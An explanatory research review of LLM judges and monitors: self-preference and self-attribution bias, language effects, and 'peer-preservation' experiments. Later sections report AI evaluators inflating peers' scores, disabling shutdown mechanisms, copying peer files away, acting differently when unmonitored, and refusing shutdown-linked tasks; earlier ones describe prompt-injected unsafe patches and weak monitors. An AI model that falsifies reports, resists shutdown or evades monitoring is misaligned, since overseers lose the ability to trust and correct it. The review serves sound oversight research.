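Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. The bias score is

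$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times. The baseline, $\rho_{\text{null}}$, is the share of pairs from two other models in which it chose a particular answer, picked in advance, both times.

Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, 31 percentage points above its baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19%, 23 points below its baseline of 42%. Six of the eight models that favoured themselves could pick out a clearly better answer at least 80% of the time in a separate test, so skill at judging didn't prevent the bias.

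The individual scores are less certain than they look because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they rated the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. The baseline also doesn't show whether other judges would have preferred LongCat's answers. If they would have, part of LongCat's score reflects a style that judges generally like.

### One action, three presentations

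Self-attribution bias is easier to isolate because the work under review stays the same. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the baseline format, a user pastes an action into a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it within one reply. In the previous-turn format, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating. The engineer's morning question to her agent would fit the previous-turn format.

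In one test by Khullar and colleagues, models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for real software problems and rated whether they were correct. The researchers then used the software's own tests to determine which patches worked. They evaluated the ratings using AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the ledger experiment. Here it is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a failing one.

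When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, which means it ranked a failing patch above a working one in about 1 of every 100 pairs. When the patch appeared as its own work, the AUROC fell to 0.89 in the same-turn format and 0.92 in the previous-turn format, or about 11 and 8 wrong pairs per 100. Its ratings rose more for failing patches, which an overseer most needs to be warned about, than for working ones.

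In another test, on security, researchers planted comments in the code that seemed to come from its maintainers and asked for unsafe methods. Hiding instructions in material a model reads is an attack called prompt injection. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed the planted instruction, so every patch was unsafe. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work.

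In a simulated company, a model with access to email could leak confidential documents to outsiders. A Claude Opus model sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but rated the same leak 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. The opposite reversal was five to ten times less common.

The bias appeared in every model, though not in every test. It was strongest when a model rated its own work, and often disappeared when the researchers presented another model's work as the rater's own. The wording of the question therefore can't fully explain the bias, because a question that invited kinder ratings would have raised the scores of other models' work too. Khullar and colleagues don't know what causes the effect, but think it unlikely that these models were deliberately protecting themselves.

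When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before it gave its security ratings, the bias sometimes weakened but showed no consistent trend. They did not test this with other models or on other tasks.

### Why tests on fixed examples overrate self-review

Developers usually test monitors on a fixed set of actions taken by people or other models. This is a convenient way to test every monitor on the same examples, but it leaves out cases where a monitor reviews its own actions, which is when self-attribution bias is strongest.

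Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches in both self-attributing formats, while GPT-5 scored only 0.89 and 0.92 on the same kind of patches because it had written them. The two reviewers' different abilities could explain part of the gap, but GPT-5 also reached 0.99 in a new conversation, so it could judge these patches well. A developer who saw only Claude Sonnet 4's result could reasonably conclude that the formats were harmless.

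The developer might also set the wrong threshold. Suppose she tests a monitor on 100 bad patches from other models. Two get a rating of 7 or more, and another ten get 5 or 6. She lets the monitor approve anything rated 7 or higher, expecting 2% of bad patches to pass. If the monitor rates its own bad patches two points higher, 12% of them will pass, and she won't have seen this in her test because it included only patches from other models.

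A better test has the model do the work itself and then rate it in the format the developer plans to use. Fixed examples can also mislead in the other direction. When essays the models had not written were attributed to them, the average shift in ratings ranged from 0.74 points in a model's own favour to 2.42 points against it.

### Does it matter if the judge is told who wrote the work?

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether telling a model who wrote an unsafe patch changed its rating of the patch. In a new conversation, they said that the model had written it, said that another model had, or did not mention an author. A model's average ratings across these three conditions were typically within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Presenting the patch as the model's own earlier reply had a much larger effect.

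*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. In the study, ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and did this 30 times. The same models then rated the selections on four seven-point scales, for qualities such as originality. The models wrote no stories, so none could recognise its own prose.

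Without labels, seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than others'. This preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues accounted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same ratings. They take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But every selection used the same ready-made sentences, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of familiar wording.

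They then labelled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. A selection scored 0.43 points higher on average with the "own" label than with the "other" label, and it made no difference whether the label was true. Six judges raised their ratings for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings for "own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for "other" work.

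The two results are closer than they first appear. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of a ten-point one. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the label changed the overall score by only 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, a difference that Khullar and colleagues would count as small. The "own" label also lowered feasibility ratings, so it doesn't always help.

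The material differed too. A judge can look for a definite security flaw in code known to have one, but the appeal of a set of story ingredients is largely a matter of taste, so a label may influence that judgment more. Chae and colleagues never presented a selection as the judge's earlier reply, so they can't say whether that would have mattered more than the label. A developer should leave out authorship labels, but shouldn't expect this to fix a review that takes place in the agent's own conversation.

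### When applicants and employers use the same model

Self-preference can also harm people whose work competes with a model's. Many job applicants now use language models to polish their résumés, and employers use these models to screen applications. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studies what happens when both use the same model.

One study used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models came into wide use. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its own summary with the person's and picked the stronger one. Both summaries described the same candidate, so only the writing differed.

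Xu and colleagues found that the five larger models favored their own summaries over a person's by 67 to 82 percentage points, after adjusting for features such as length, tone and sentence structure. This is the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the person's, so GPT-4o, at 82 points, chose its own about 91% of the time. The researchers also hired people to compare some of the summaries. The three models in this part chose their own even in cases where the raters thought the person's was better.

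To estimate the effect on hiring, researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each simulation, five candidates appeared twice, once with a summary they had written and once with one written by the screening model, and the model chose four of the ten résumés for interview. Applicants who used the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those who wrote their own summaries, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Applicants cannot correct for this without knowing which model the employer uses.

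A model that prefers its own summaries to a person's may mostly be favouring text from language models in general, since this comparison can't distinguish that from self-preference. When both summaries came from models, the bias was much weaker. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12 to 16 points, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when human raters decided which summary was better. An applicant who writes without a model is at a disadvantage under either explanation, but switching to a different screening model might not help.

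### Starting a new conversation

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to copy the action into a new conversation and ask the model to rate it there. GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.99 on its own patches in this format. This takes more compute than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the agent's conversation. Khullar and colleagues tested only short tasks, so it isn't clear how much the bias matters after an agent has worked for hours.

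A new conversation removes the appearance of authorship but not the model's blind spots, such as the payment agent's about edited tests.

### Hiding the author

Hiding the author to reduce self-preference requires disguising the style as well as removing the name. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges became worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong. People who compared 500 original and altered answers found them equally good, so the drop in preference was not simply due to worse answers.

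They then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer. Both answers were now in the judge's own words, but its preference for its own wrong answers increased. Without a difference in style, the judge probably chose the answer it agreed with. Rewording can't remove that preference, because an answer has to keep its meaning for a judge to evaluate it.

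### Using a different judge

Having a different model do the review should avoid most self-attribution bias, because that model did not write the work. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends using one model or model family only for judging, never in the systems under test. It also warns that the bias may persist if the models were trained on overlapping text.

Xu and colleagues tried adding judges instead of replacing the original. They had the screening model vote together with two very small Llama models that showed little self-preference, and GPT-4o's bias fell from 82 points to 30. But much of this reduction could be noise. In the study by Yang and colleagues, one of these small models, Llama-3.2-3B, picked the clearly better of two answers only 51% of the time, about as often as a coin flip. Two voters who really did flip coins would outvote GPT-4o a quarter of the time. If $p$ is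 the chance that GPT-4o picks its own summary, the panel would pick it with probability

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\,p + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p$$

With $p$ at 0.91, this is about 0.71, so the bias would fall from 82 to 41 points even though the extra votes contained no information about the résumés. A smaller bias alone therefore doesn't show that a panel makes better choices.

### Changing how the judge decides

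Instructions alone have had mixed success. Telling the screening models to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the summary reduced the bias from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3-70B, but only from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. When Barzdukas and colleagues reminded their Llama judge about self-preference, it corrected none of its illegitimate choices.

Yang and colleagues had model judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Much of that average came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 70%, and the other three improved far less.

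Studies disagree about whether having the judge reason at length first reduces its preference for its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that it reduced illegitimate self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of a benefit after their correction. Both findings could be right, because reasoning may help a judge solve a maths problem and so accept fewer wrong answers from any model, including itself. That would lower the uncorrected measure of self-preference without changing how the judge treats its own work.

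Barzdukas and colleagues also tried steering, which changes a model's activations while it works. In one version, they took the judge's average activations during fair decisions, subtracted its average during biased ones, and added the difference to its activations during new comparisons. Three of the four steering methods reversed 97% of the illegitimate choices, but they also reversed 47%, 87% and 93% of the legitimate ones, where the judge had been right to prefer its own summary. A judge that always voted against itself would reverse every choice of both kinds, so the two methods with the highest figures may have done little more than make the judge vote against itself. Fine-tuning corrected 49% of the illegitimate choices and reversed 11% of the legitimate ones. These results come from a single small judge, and steering is only possible for someone with access to the model's internals.

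## Does the language of the evidence change the verdict?

In the payment example, the judge read an English translation of the supplier's Korean comments. The engineer could also have given it the original Korean. English is probably the judge's best language, but with only a translation, it can't notice the translator's mistakes. Reading the original avoids those mistakes, but the judge may understand Korean less well, or react to how the text is written instead of what it means.

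Judges' verdicts often change with the language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) describes an experiment by Fu and Liu with five judges and 25 languages. The judges' consistency across languages averaged about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was lower still for languages with little text for models to learn from.

Shared language habits can also tie a judge to the system it reviews. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026), developers usually train multilingual models mainly on English and then adapt them with translated or model-written text. Two models from competing companies may therefore both have learned Korean that resembles translated English. If so, the judge may accept awkward or wrong phrasing that a Korean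 reader would question.

### A preference for machine-translated text

Translationese is the slightly unnatural style of translated text. Zhang and colleagues use "translationese bias" for a judge's tendency to prefer machine-translated text to human-written text, even when the translated text contains errors. They tested 30 languages, ten each with high, medium and low resources, on 200 reading-comprehension items per language. Each item paired a human-written text with a version of about the same length that a translation model had translated into another language and back. The judge saw every pair in both orders. The bias score counts only pairs where it chose the same text both times:

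$$S_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge chose the machine text both times}}{\text{pairs where the judge chose the same text both times}}$$

GPT-4o showed little bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones.

The machine text also contained planted errors, so a perfect judge would never choose it. On open-ended questions, a Qwen3 judge chose the faulty text in 9% of its consistent verdicts for high-resource languages, 11% for medium-resource languages and 27% for low-resource languages. The figure was 4.5% for English and 47% for Yoruba.

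Poor reading may explain these results better than a preference for translationese. A judge that couldn't read Yoruba and guessed would score about 50%. In two of the three examples the paper prints, the faulty text matches the human text word for word except for the planted error, so the two don't differ in style. Planting the same errors in the human text would help separate the explanations, because a judge that reads badly would miss those too, while one that prefers translationese would miss fewer of them. Either way, the judge passes more faulty text in low-resource languages, which is a problem for an overseer.

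### Closeness to English and predictability

Zhang and colleagues propose two causes. One is that a judge favours text that it represents internally in much the same way as English. To measure this, they compared a text's activations with the average activations for English at each layer of the model:

$$\text{LAS}(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\cos\big(\mathbf{h}_l(x),\, \mathbf{c}_{\text{en},l}\big), \qquad \text{CAD} = \text{LAS}(x_H) - \text{LAS}(x_M)$$

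Here $\mathbf{h}_l(x)$ is the representation of text $x$ at layer $l$, $\mathbf{c}_{\text{en},l}$ is the English average at that layer, and $L$ is the number of layers. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The difference, CAD, is negative when the machine text $x_M$ is closer to English than the human text $x_H$.

The other proposed cause is predictability, much like the familiarity that may lead judges to prefer their own writing. The researchers measured how surprising each token was to a model that had already seen an English translation of the text:

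$$\text{CSS}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{\text{en}}, x_{<t}), \qquad \text{SSR} = \frac{\text{CSS}(x_M)}{\text{CSS}(x_H)}$$

If the average surprise is 1.5 for the machine text and 2.0 for the human text, the ratio is 0.75. Any ratio below 1 means the machine text was easier to predict.

The machine texts that judges preferred tended to have low ratios. The evidence on closeness to English is contradictory. According to the main text, machine text won more often when it was closer to English than the human text was, but according to an appendix, its win rate rose with CAD, which would mean the opposite. Both findings are only correlations, and the researchers acknowledge they can't trace the bias to particular training data.

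They then fine-tuned a judge to separate these two signals from the information it uses for its verdict. On the open-ended questions in low-resource languages, it chose the faulty text 16% of the time, down from 27%. The same method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a multilingual test from 86% to 91%, so some of the improvement may come from better judging in general.

### When one of the answers is in English

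A judge might also prefer English itself. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested this with exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Seven judges each chose between a correct answer and a wrong one, with one of the two in English and the other in another language. The instructions told them to ignore the language. English preference is the difference between two accuracies:

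$$\text{ENPref} = \text{Acc}(\text{English answer is correct}) - \text{Acc}(\text{other answer is correct})$$

Suppose a judge choosing between an English answer and a Swahili one is right 85% of the time when the English answer is correct and 65% of the time when the Swahili answer is correct. Its English preference is the difference, 20 percentage points. The judge chooses the English answer 85% of the time when it is correct and 35% of the time when it is wrong. If the two cases are equally common, it chooses English 60% of the time overall, although English is correct only half the time.

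Most judges preferred English answers when the question was in English, but their preferences differed when it was in the other language. Aya-Expanse-32B, which was designed for multilingual use, still almost always preferred English. M-Prometheus-14B, which was trained for multilingual judging, almost always preferred the language of the question. Another judge's preference varied with the language of the question. An overseer therefore can't infer the direction of a judge's bias from a developer's claim that it is multilingual.

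Zhou and colleagues also tested whether predictability explained these preferences. Judges only modestly favored the more predictable answer (surprise and preference had correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4). Knowing the language as well improved predictions of the judge's choice, especially for Yoruba. But the researchers measured predictability after GPT-4.1 had rewritten the answers in each judge's usual style. This added noise, which makes predictability look less important than it is and language more important.

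*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found no general preference for English. Four judges compared good English answers with their Chinese translations and declared a tie in 82% to 98% of cases. Otherwise, they picked Chinese more often than English. The judges in the earlier experiment could not declare a tie, so a slight preference could decide any case where they were unsure. The two studies also used different judges and mostly different languages.

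Studies of judges that score one answer at a time have also produced conflicting results. Zhou and colleagues cite several in which judges gave lower scores to text in low-resource languages, while *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites one that found more lenient ratings. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for each language would therefore be unsafe without measurements for the particular judge and task.

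### Translating replies before judging them

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 English scenarios in which a government limits a right, then used Google Translate to put them into seven other languages. Eleven models responded in each language. The researchers translated the replies into English before the judge, GPT-4.1, scored them from 1 (strongly rejects the limit) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Most models endorsed limits more in Chinese and Hindi than in English.

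To check the translations, the researchers translated the scenarios back into English and compared them with the originals. Average similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, was 0.92 or higher for every language except Zulu, at 0.81. One Russian scenario scored 0.144, although every Russian scenario shared most of its words with the original. Either a few changed words badly altered the meaning or the similarity measure failed, and someone would have to read the scenario to tell which.

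Back-translation can hide an ambiguous word, as with "fixed" in the payment log. In one scenario, a hurricane has left much of a country "without power", and the government puts people in shelters under surveillance. The Chinese version uses *quanli*, which means authority, not electricity, but would probably be translated back as "power". A model given a scenario in which a region has been left without authority might more readily justify emergency measures, and the researchers would then record a difference between languages that was caused by the translation. The test also covered only the scenarios, not the translated replies that the judge scored.

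Samway and colleagues had another model, Gemma 3 27B, score the replies twice, once in English translation and once in the original language. The two sets of scores had similar distributions for most of the languages and models tested. In Zulu, the translations scored closer on average to endorsing limits on rights than the originals did, and more of their scores were at the extremes. The researchers suggest that translation may have lost information.

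They may be right, but the comparison can't establish which set of Zulu scores is more accurate. Gemma may read Zulu badly, and no Zulu speaker scored the same replies. Comparing distributions can also hide errors in the other languages. If translation raises one reply from 2 to 4 and lowers another from 4 to 2, the distribution stays the same.

### How a lost hedge changes a score

An invented example shows how this kind of loss can happen. The engineer asks the Korean supplier's AI assistant whether the duplicate-charge fault has been fixed. The assistant replies *sujeongdoen geot gatseumnida*, "it seems to have been fixed". The translator writes "It has been fixed." A judge rates how certain the assistant is, from 1 to 5, and the company releases the software if the rating is 4 or more. The judge would give the original a 3 but gives the translation a 5, so the release goes ahead.

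Even a careful translation can mislead the judge, because Korean speakers also use *geot gatseumnida* to sound polite when they are quite sure. If the assistant had checked the repair and was only being polite, translating the phrase as "it seems" would make it sound less certain than it was. The judge would give it a 3, and the company would hold back working software. A translator, or a judge that reads the Korean, has to decide from the context which meaning applies.

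In the human-rights study, dropping conditions in translation could turn a conditional endorsement (4) into a strong one (5) and a conditional rejection (2) into a strong one (1). That would explain the more extreme Zulu scores. It would raise the average only if conditional endorsements were more common than conditional rejections, or if the translator dropped conditions from endorsements more often than from rejections.

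### Native speakers, second readings and known answers

A native speaker can tell whether a hedge is real. Ideally, the speaker scores a sample of replies in the original language before seeing the translation or the judge's score. One speaker per reply may not be enough, since people also disagree. Two machine-learning students who scored 100 replies for Samway and colleagues gave the same score only 56% of the time, though their scores were within one point 95% of the time. The speakers also have to cover each language that matters. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, lists one study that checked its judge against human labels only in English, which is little evidence of how the judge performs in Zulu.

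Having a model judge both the original and the translation costs much less. If the scores differ, a bilingual person can read that reply. If they agree, the judge may still have made the same mistake twice, for instance by treating every polite Korean phrase as a sign of doubt. Voting across languages isn't a reliable way to settle disagreements. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found that such votes were unstable and did much worse than a single judge on two tests. One likely reason is that verdicts in languages the judge reads badly can outvote a correct verdict in a language it reads well.

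Bilingual items with known answers can show which verdict is wrong when a judge's verdict changes with the language. Yin used 419 pairs of responses in which one was known to follow the instructions better, and presented each pair in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. All four judges were most accurate in English, by 3 to 6 percentage points over Chinese. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of verdicts changed with the language. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy was only 4.5 points lower in Chinese, but about 9% of its verdicts went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average, but an overseer who relies on individual verdicts should care about all of them.

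Such items are reliable only if their translations are accurate. Yin produced the Chinese and mixed versions with GPT-4.1 mini, which was also one of the four judges. If the translation accidentally corrected a mistake in the worse response, a judge that preferred that response would be unfairly marked wrong. An automatic check looked for missing text, large changes in length and altered numbers, but not for changes in meaning. Excluding the 19 items it flagged lowered the share of changed verdicts only slightly, to a range of 9.1% to 13.8%.

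The engineer could have a bilingual colleague write a small set of test items for her own purpose, such as pairs of Korean replies that have the same polite ending and differ only in whether the assistant has checked the repair. A judge that rates both replies in a pair as equally certain is not reliable enough to decide on the release, whether it reads the Korean or the English.

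## Would an AI intermediary protect another AI on purpose?

A judge protects an agent on purpose when it detects the agent's fault and reports something else. A judge that misreads a polite Korean phrase makes an honest mistake, and so does one that shares the agent's blind spots or unintentionally goes easy on its own work.

The remedy depends on why the judge passed the edited payment test. If it had a blind spot, a more capable judge might well catch the edit. But if it was protecting the other AI, a more capable judge with the same motive might only write a more convincing false report.

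In a narrow sense, an AI intermediary protects another AI on purpose only when it assesses the other system correctly but reports something different because of how an accurate report would affect that system.

### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence that an intermediary protected another AI on purpose would be a correct private assessment alongside a false report. Suppose an AI judge marks 20 of another AI's answers, of which 14 are right. If the judge counts 14 in its reasoning but reports 17, it was able to mark the answers correctly and still reported a different result. Where the reasoning isn't available, a tester can check whether the same model marks the same answers correctly in a new conversation with nothing at stake.

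A tester can also change the consequences of a score while keeping the answers the same. A judge that can't recognise a wrong answer will miss it whether or not a bad score leads to a shutdown, so errors that appear only when a shutdown is at stake need another explanation. Likewise, a judge that scores accurately when told that people will check its work, but generously when told that nobody will, is able to score accurately.

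An agent's reasoning text alone can mislead readers about whether it is scheming. *SchemeArena* (2026) tested five agents for scheming, in which an agent appears to comply while it pursues a hidden goal. Under pressure, agents often wrote about scheming but didn't do it. In other cases they schemed without writing about it.

### The peer-preservation experiments

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) looked for such evidence. Peer-preservation is their term for a model acting to protect another model when nobody has asked it to. The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference. AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Shook AI Safety* says *Science* published it in April 2026, but this seems to be a mistake.

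The researchers tested eight models: Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, and three open models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company called OpenBrain. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes the set-up in detail. In one task, the model had to score 20 answers from a second agent and write a report. According to a policy document, the company would shut down any agent whose average score fell below a minimum, which was 80% for factual questions. The second agent's answers were bad enough to fail. In a similar task, the model graded another agent's financial results from A to C. The results deserved a C, which also meant shutdown.

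Nobody asked the model to protect its peer agent. In the setup closest to real use, the model learned about the peer from a memory file that its instructions encouraged it to read. The file summarised 47 rounds of games in which players can cooperate or exploit each other. The researchers chose games because this history would then be unrelated to the evaluation. The file gave a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

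To separate protection from ordinary error, the researchers also ran the tasks without mentioning any shutdown policy. They counted a score as inflated if it lifted the peer above the threshold, and calculated

$$\text{Misrepresentation} = \frac{\text{inflated scores with the policy}}{\text{runs with the policy}} - \frac{\text{inflated scores without it}}{\text{runs without it}}$$

If a model inflates the score in 30 of 50 runs with the policy and 5 of 50 without it, the difference is 50 percentage points (60% − 10%). Blind spots, leniency or bad arithmetic could explain the 5 baseline cases, and the subtraction removes about that many from the 30. It doesn't identify which of the 30 reports the model falsified because of the policy.

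If the baseline drops the pass mark along with the shutdown, the pass mark itself could explain some of the difference by drawing scores towards it. A tighter control would keep the 80% mark but attach a minor consequence to it, such as an extra review.

In another version, some evaluators were told that staff would review their decisions, and others were told that nobody would. But the first group was also threatened with retraining or replacement for inaccurate scores, so more accurate scores could come from that threat as well as from the expectation of review. The follow-up's main measure for this version is whether the evaluator carried out the shutdown, so its headline figures are not rates of false scores either.

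### What the evaluators did

All eight models protected peers in some way. Besides inflating scores, they interfered with shutdown settings, behaved differently when unmonitored, or moved the peer's files to safety. The paper reports rates of up to 99%, but that figure is not the rate of false reports. Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of runs with a trusted peer, and that Gemini 3 Pro moved files in up to 97% of runs. These figures are shares of runs, while those for inflated scores are differences from a baseline, so the two can't be compared directly.

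The models' reasoning, which they wrote on a scratch pad after the researchers told them nobody would monitor it, is more informative about judges. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Flash weighed reporting accurate scores against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical justifications for marking wrong answers as right, and reasoned that this would bring the peer above the threshold. A judge that believed the answers were correct would not have needed the threshold to mark them.

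Models gave some protection even to uncooperative peers, and more to cooperative ones. This difference is also hard to explain as shared error. The peer's trust score has no bearing on whether its answers are right, so a judge with the same blind spots as its peer should have missed the same mistakes whatever the memory file contained.

Claude Haiku 4.5 often openly refused to complete tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown. It called the shutdown "unethical" and "harmful", argued that the peer deserved an appeal, and sometimes tried to talk the user out of it. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn she didn't know why it acted openly when most other models acted covertly. Kahn points to the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, which states that the company will try to preserve the weights of retired models. Claude might have learned from this that deleting a model is a serious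 matter, but the constitution doesn't include an instruction to protect other models.

A refusal is much less dangerous to an overseer than an inflated score, because she knows she has no report, whereas an inflated score makes a failing agent appear to pass. If the model refuses only when the peer would fail, the refusal also reveals the result. A refusal could still obstruct oversight if a company had no other way to evaluate a failing agent.

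### An independent replication

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiments on five of the eight models. It covered only the behaviours for which the original had found statistically significant effects. In most scenarios, the peer relationship had an effect in the same direction as in the original. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points.

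The replication used 50 runs per condition. With samples of that size, two measured rates near 50% can differ by almost 20 points through chance alone. Chance may not fully explain the Gemini results, because the original team also got results that differed from their published ones when they reran Gemini with an unchanged set-up. Google may have changed the model or how it is served. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than any particular rate.

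The replicators also tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, and the smaller models tended to appear more protective. Before the replicators added a reminder to read the memory file, the smallest model often skipped it and so couldn't have known about its history with the peer. Some of the apparent protection in weak models may therefore come from failing to follow instructions, so an inflated score is poor evidence of intent when the judge can barely do the task.

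### Did the scenarios invite it?

The OpenBrain documents include a failing agent's answers, a rule that will shut the agent down, and a record of how well the agent has treated the evaluator. A real evaluator would rarely see these together. The trust scores are useless for marking answers, so a model might infer that they are there for another reason and act out the story they suggest.

Earlier research on models that resist their own shutdown gives this objection some support. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, some of which interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow the shutdown. Kahn also describes Google DeepMind research from March 2026 that traced earlier cases of models scheming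 to save themselves largely to prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the assigned goal. The risk fell to almost nothing without such language, and the researchers noted that companies almost never write prompts like that.

A later Google DeepMind paper supports the same conclusion. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code. The models did not scheme unprompted, but sometimes did when prompts encouraged agency or gave them a hidden goal. In *SchemeArena*, a long-term goal also sharply increased scheming in all five agents, although some scheming occurred without any of the added pressures.

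According to Kahn, Song replied that her team's prompts contained nothing about the importance of completing the task. But the standard instructions do push the model to persist, telling it to make a coherent plan, to keep working until the task is complete, and that it needs no permission. The follow-up itself calls this text "agency-eliciting" and includes a version without it.

Even so, the DeepMind findings are weaker evidence against peer-preservation than against self-preservation. In the earlier tests, stressing the goal gave a model a reason to avoid shutdown, since a model that is switched off can't finish its task. In the peer-preservation tests, the assigned goal was an accurate evaluation, so stressing it should have made inflated scores less likely. Neither DeepMind study, as described, tested a model reporting on another model, so they can't establish how an evaluator would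 behave with ordinary prompts.

Other versions in the follow-up address the cues more directly. One replaces OpenBrain with the model's real developer, and another replaces the games with a history of chats about subjects such as weather and astronomy. A third asks the model to grade strictly by the financial data, without inflation. A model that still inflated a grade could hardly have misunderstood the request. The follow-up also includes a test in ordinary commercial agent software, where Kahn reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently moved a peer's files. But that test covers only file handling, so it doesn't measure how often models make false reports under realistic conditions.

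### Loyalty, role-play or reluctance to do harm

A model can deliberately falsify a report without being loyal to other AI models. According to Kahn, the original paper lists several possible explanations: the model may be playing a role, repeating patterns from its training data, overgeneralizing what safety training taught it about harm, or acting on a genuine tendency to preserve other models. Song acknowledges that her team doesn't know which is right, but says the practical implications are the same.

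She is right about any single false report, which misleads the engineer whatever caused it. But the explanations lead to different predictions about when false reports will occur. A judge that is playing a part should be more reliable with logs that don't suggest a story. A judge that is avoiding harm should report accurately when a bad score leads only to a repair, but might also inflate scores for people whose jobs are at risk.

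The replicators tested this last case by replacing the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire after a low score. Across four models, protection of the human and the AI did not differ significantly. Samples of this size could miss a moderate difference, but the result is evidence against a special loyalty to AI. It is consistent with a general reluctance to cause harm, but also with a model playing the role of a loyal colleague.

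Reluctance to destroy something valuable might explain some of the behaviour too. In one comparison in the follow-up, the company orders the deletion of a customer database instead of the peer's weights. This is a useful control for the file tasks, but it does little to explain why a model would change a score. For judges, the more relevant variation is the peer's identity. The standard experiments used an evaluator and peer from the same model family, so they can't show whether being from the same family mattered. The follow-up also pairs a Gemini evaluator with agents named Claude, Llama and the invented Alpha. If the evaluator protected all of them equally, replacing the judge with one from another family would not solve the problem.

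A model's reasoning text can't prove its motive. The replicators used GPT-4.1-mini to classify the reasoning in the Kimi K2.5 runs that ended in misbehaviour. In 99% of them, the reasoning included an acknowledgement that the action conflicted with the instructions and a reason for going ahead. This is good evidence that the misbehaviour wasn't a simple mistake, but the analysis seems to concern file handling, and the stated reason may not be the real cause.

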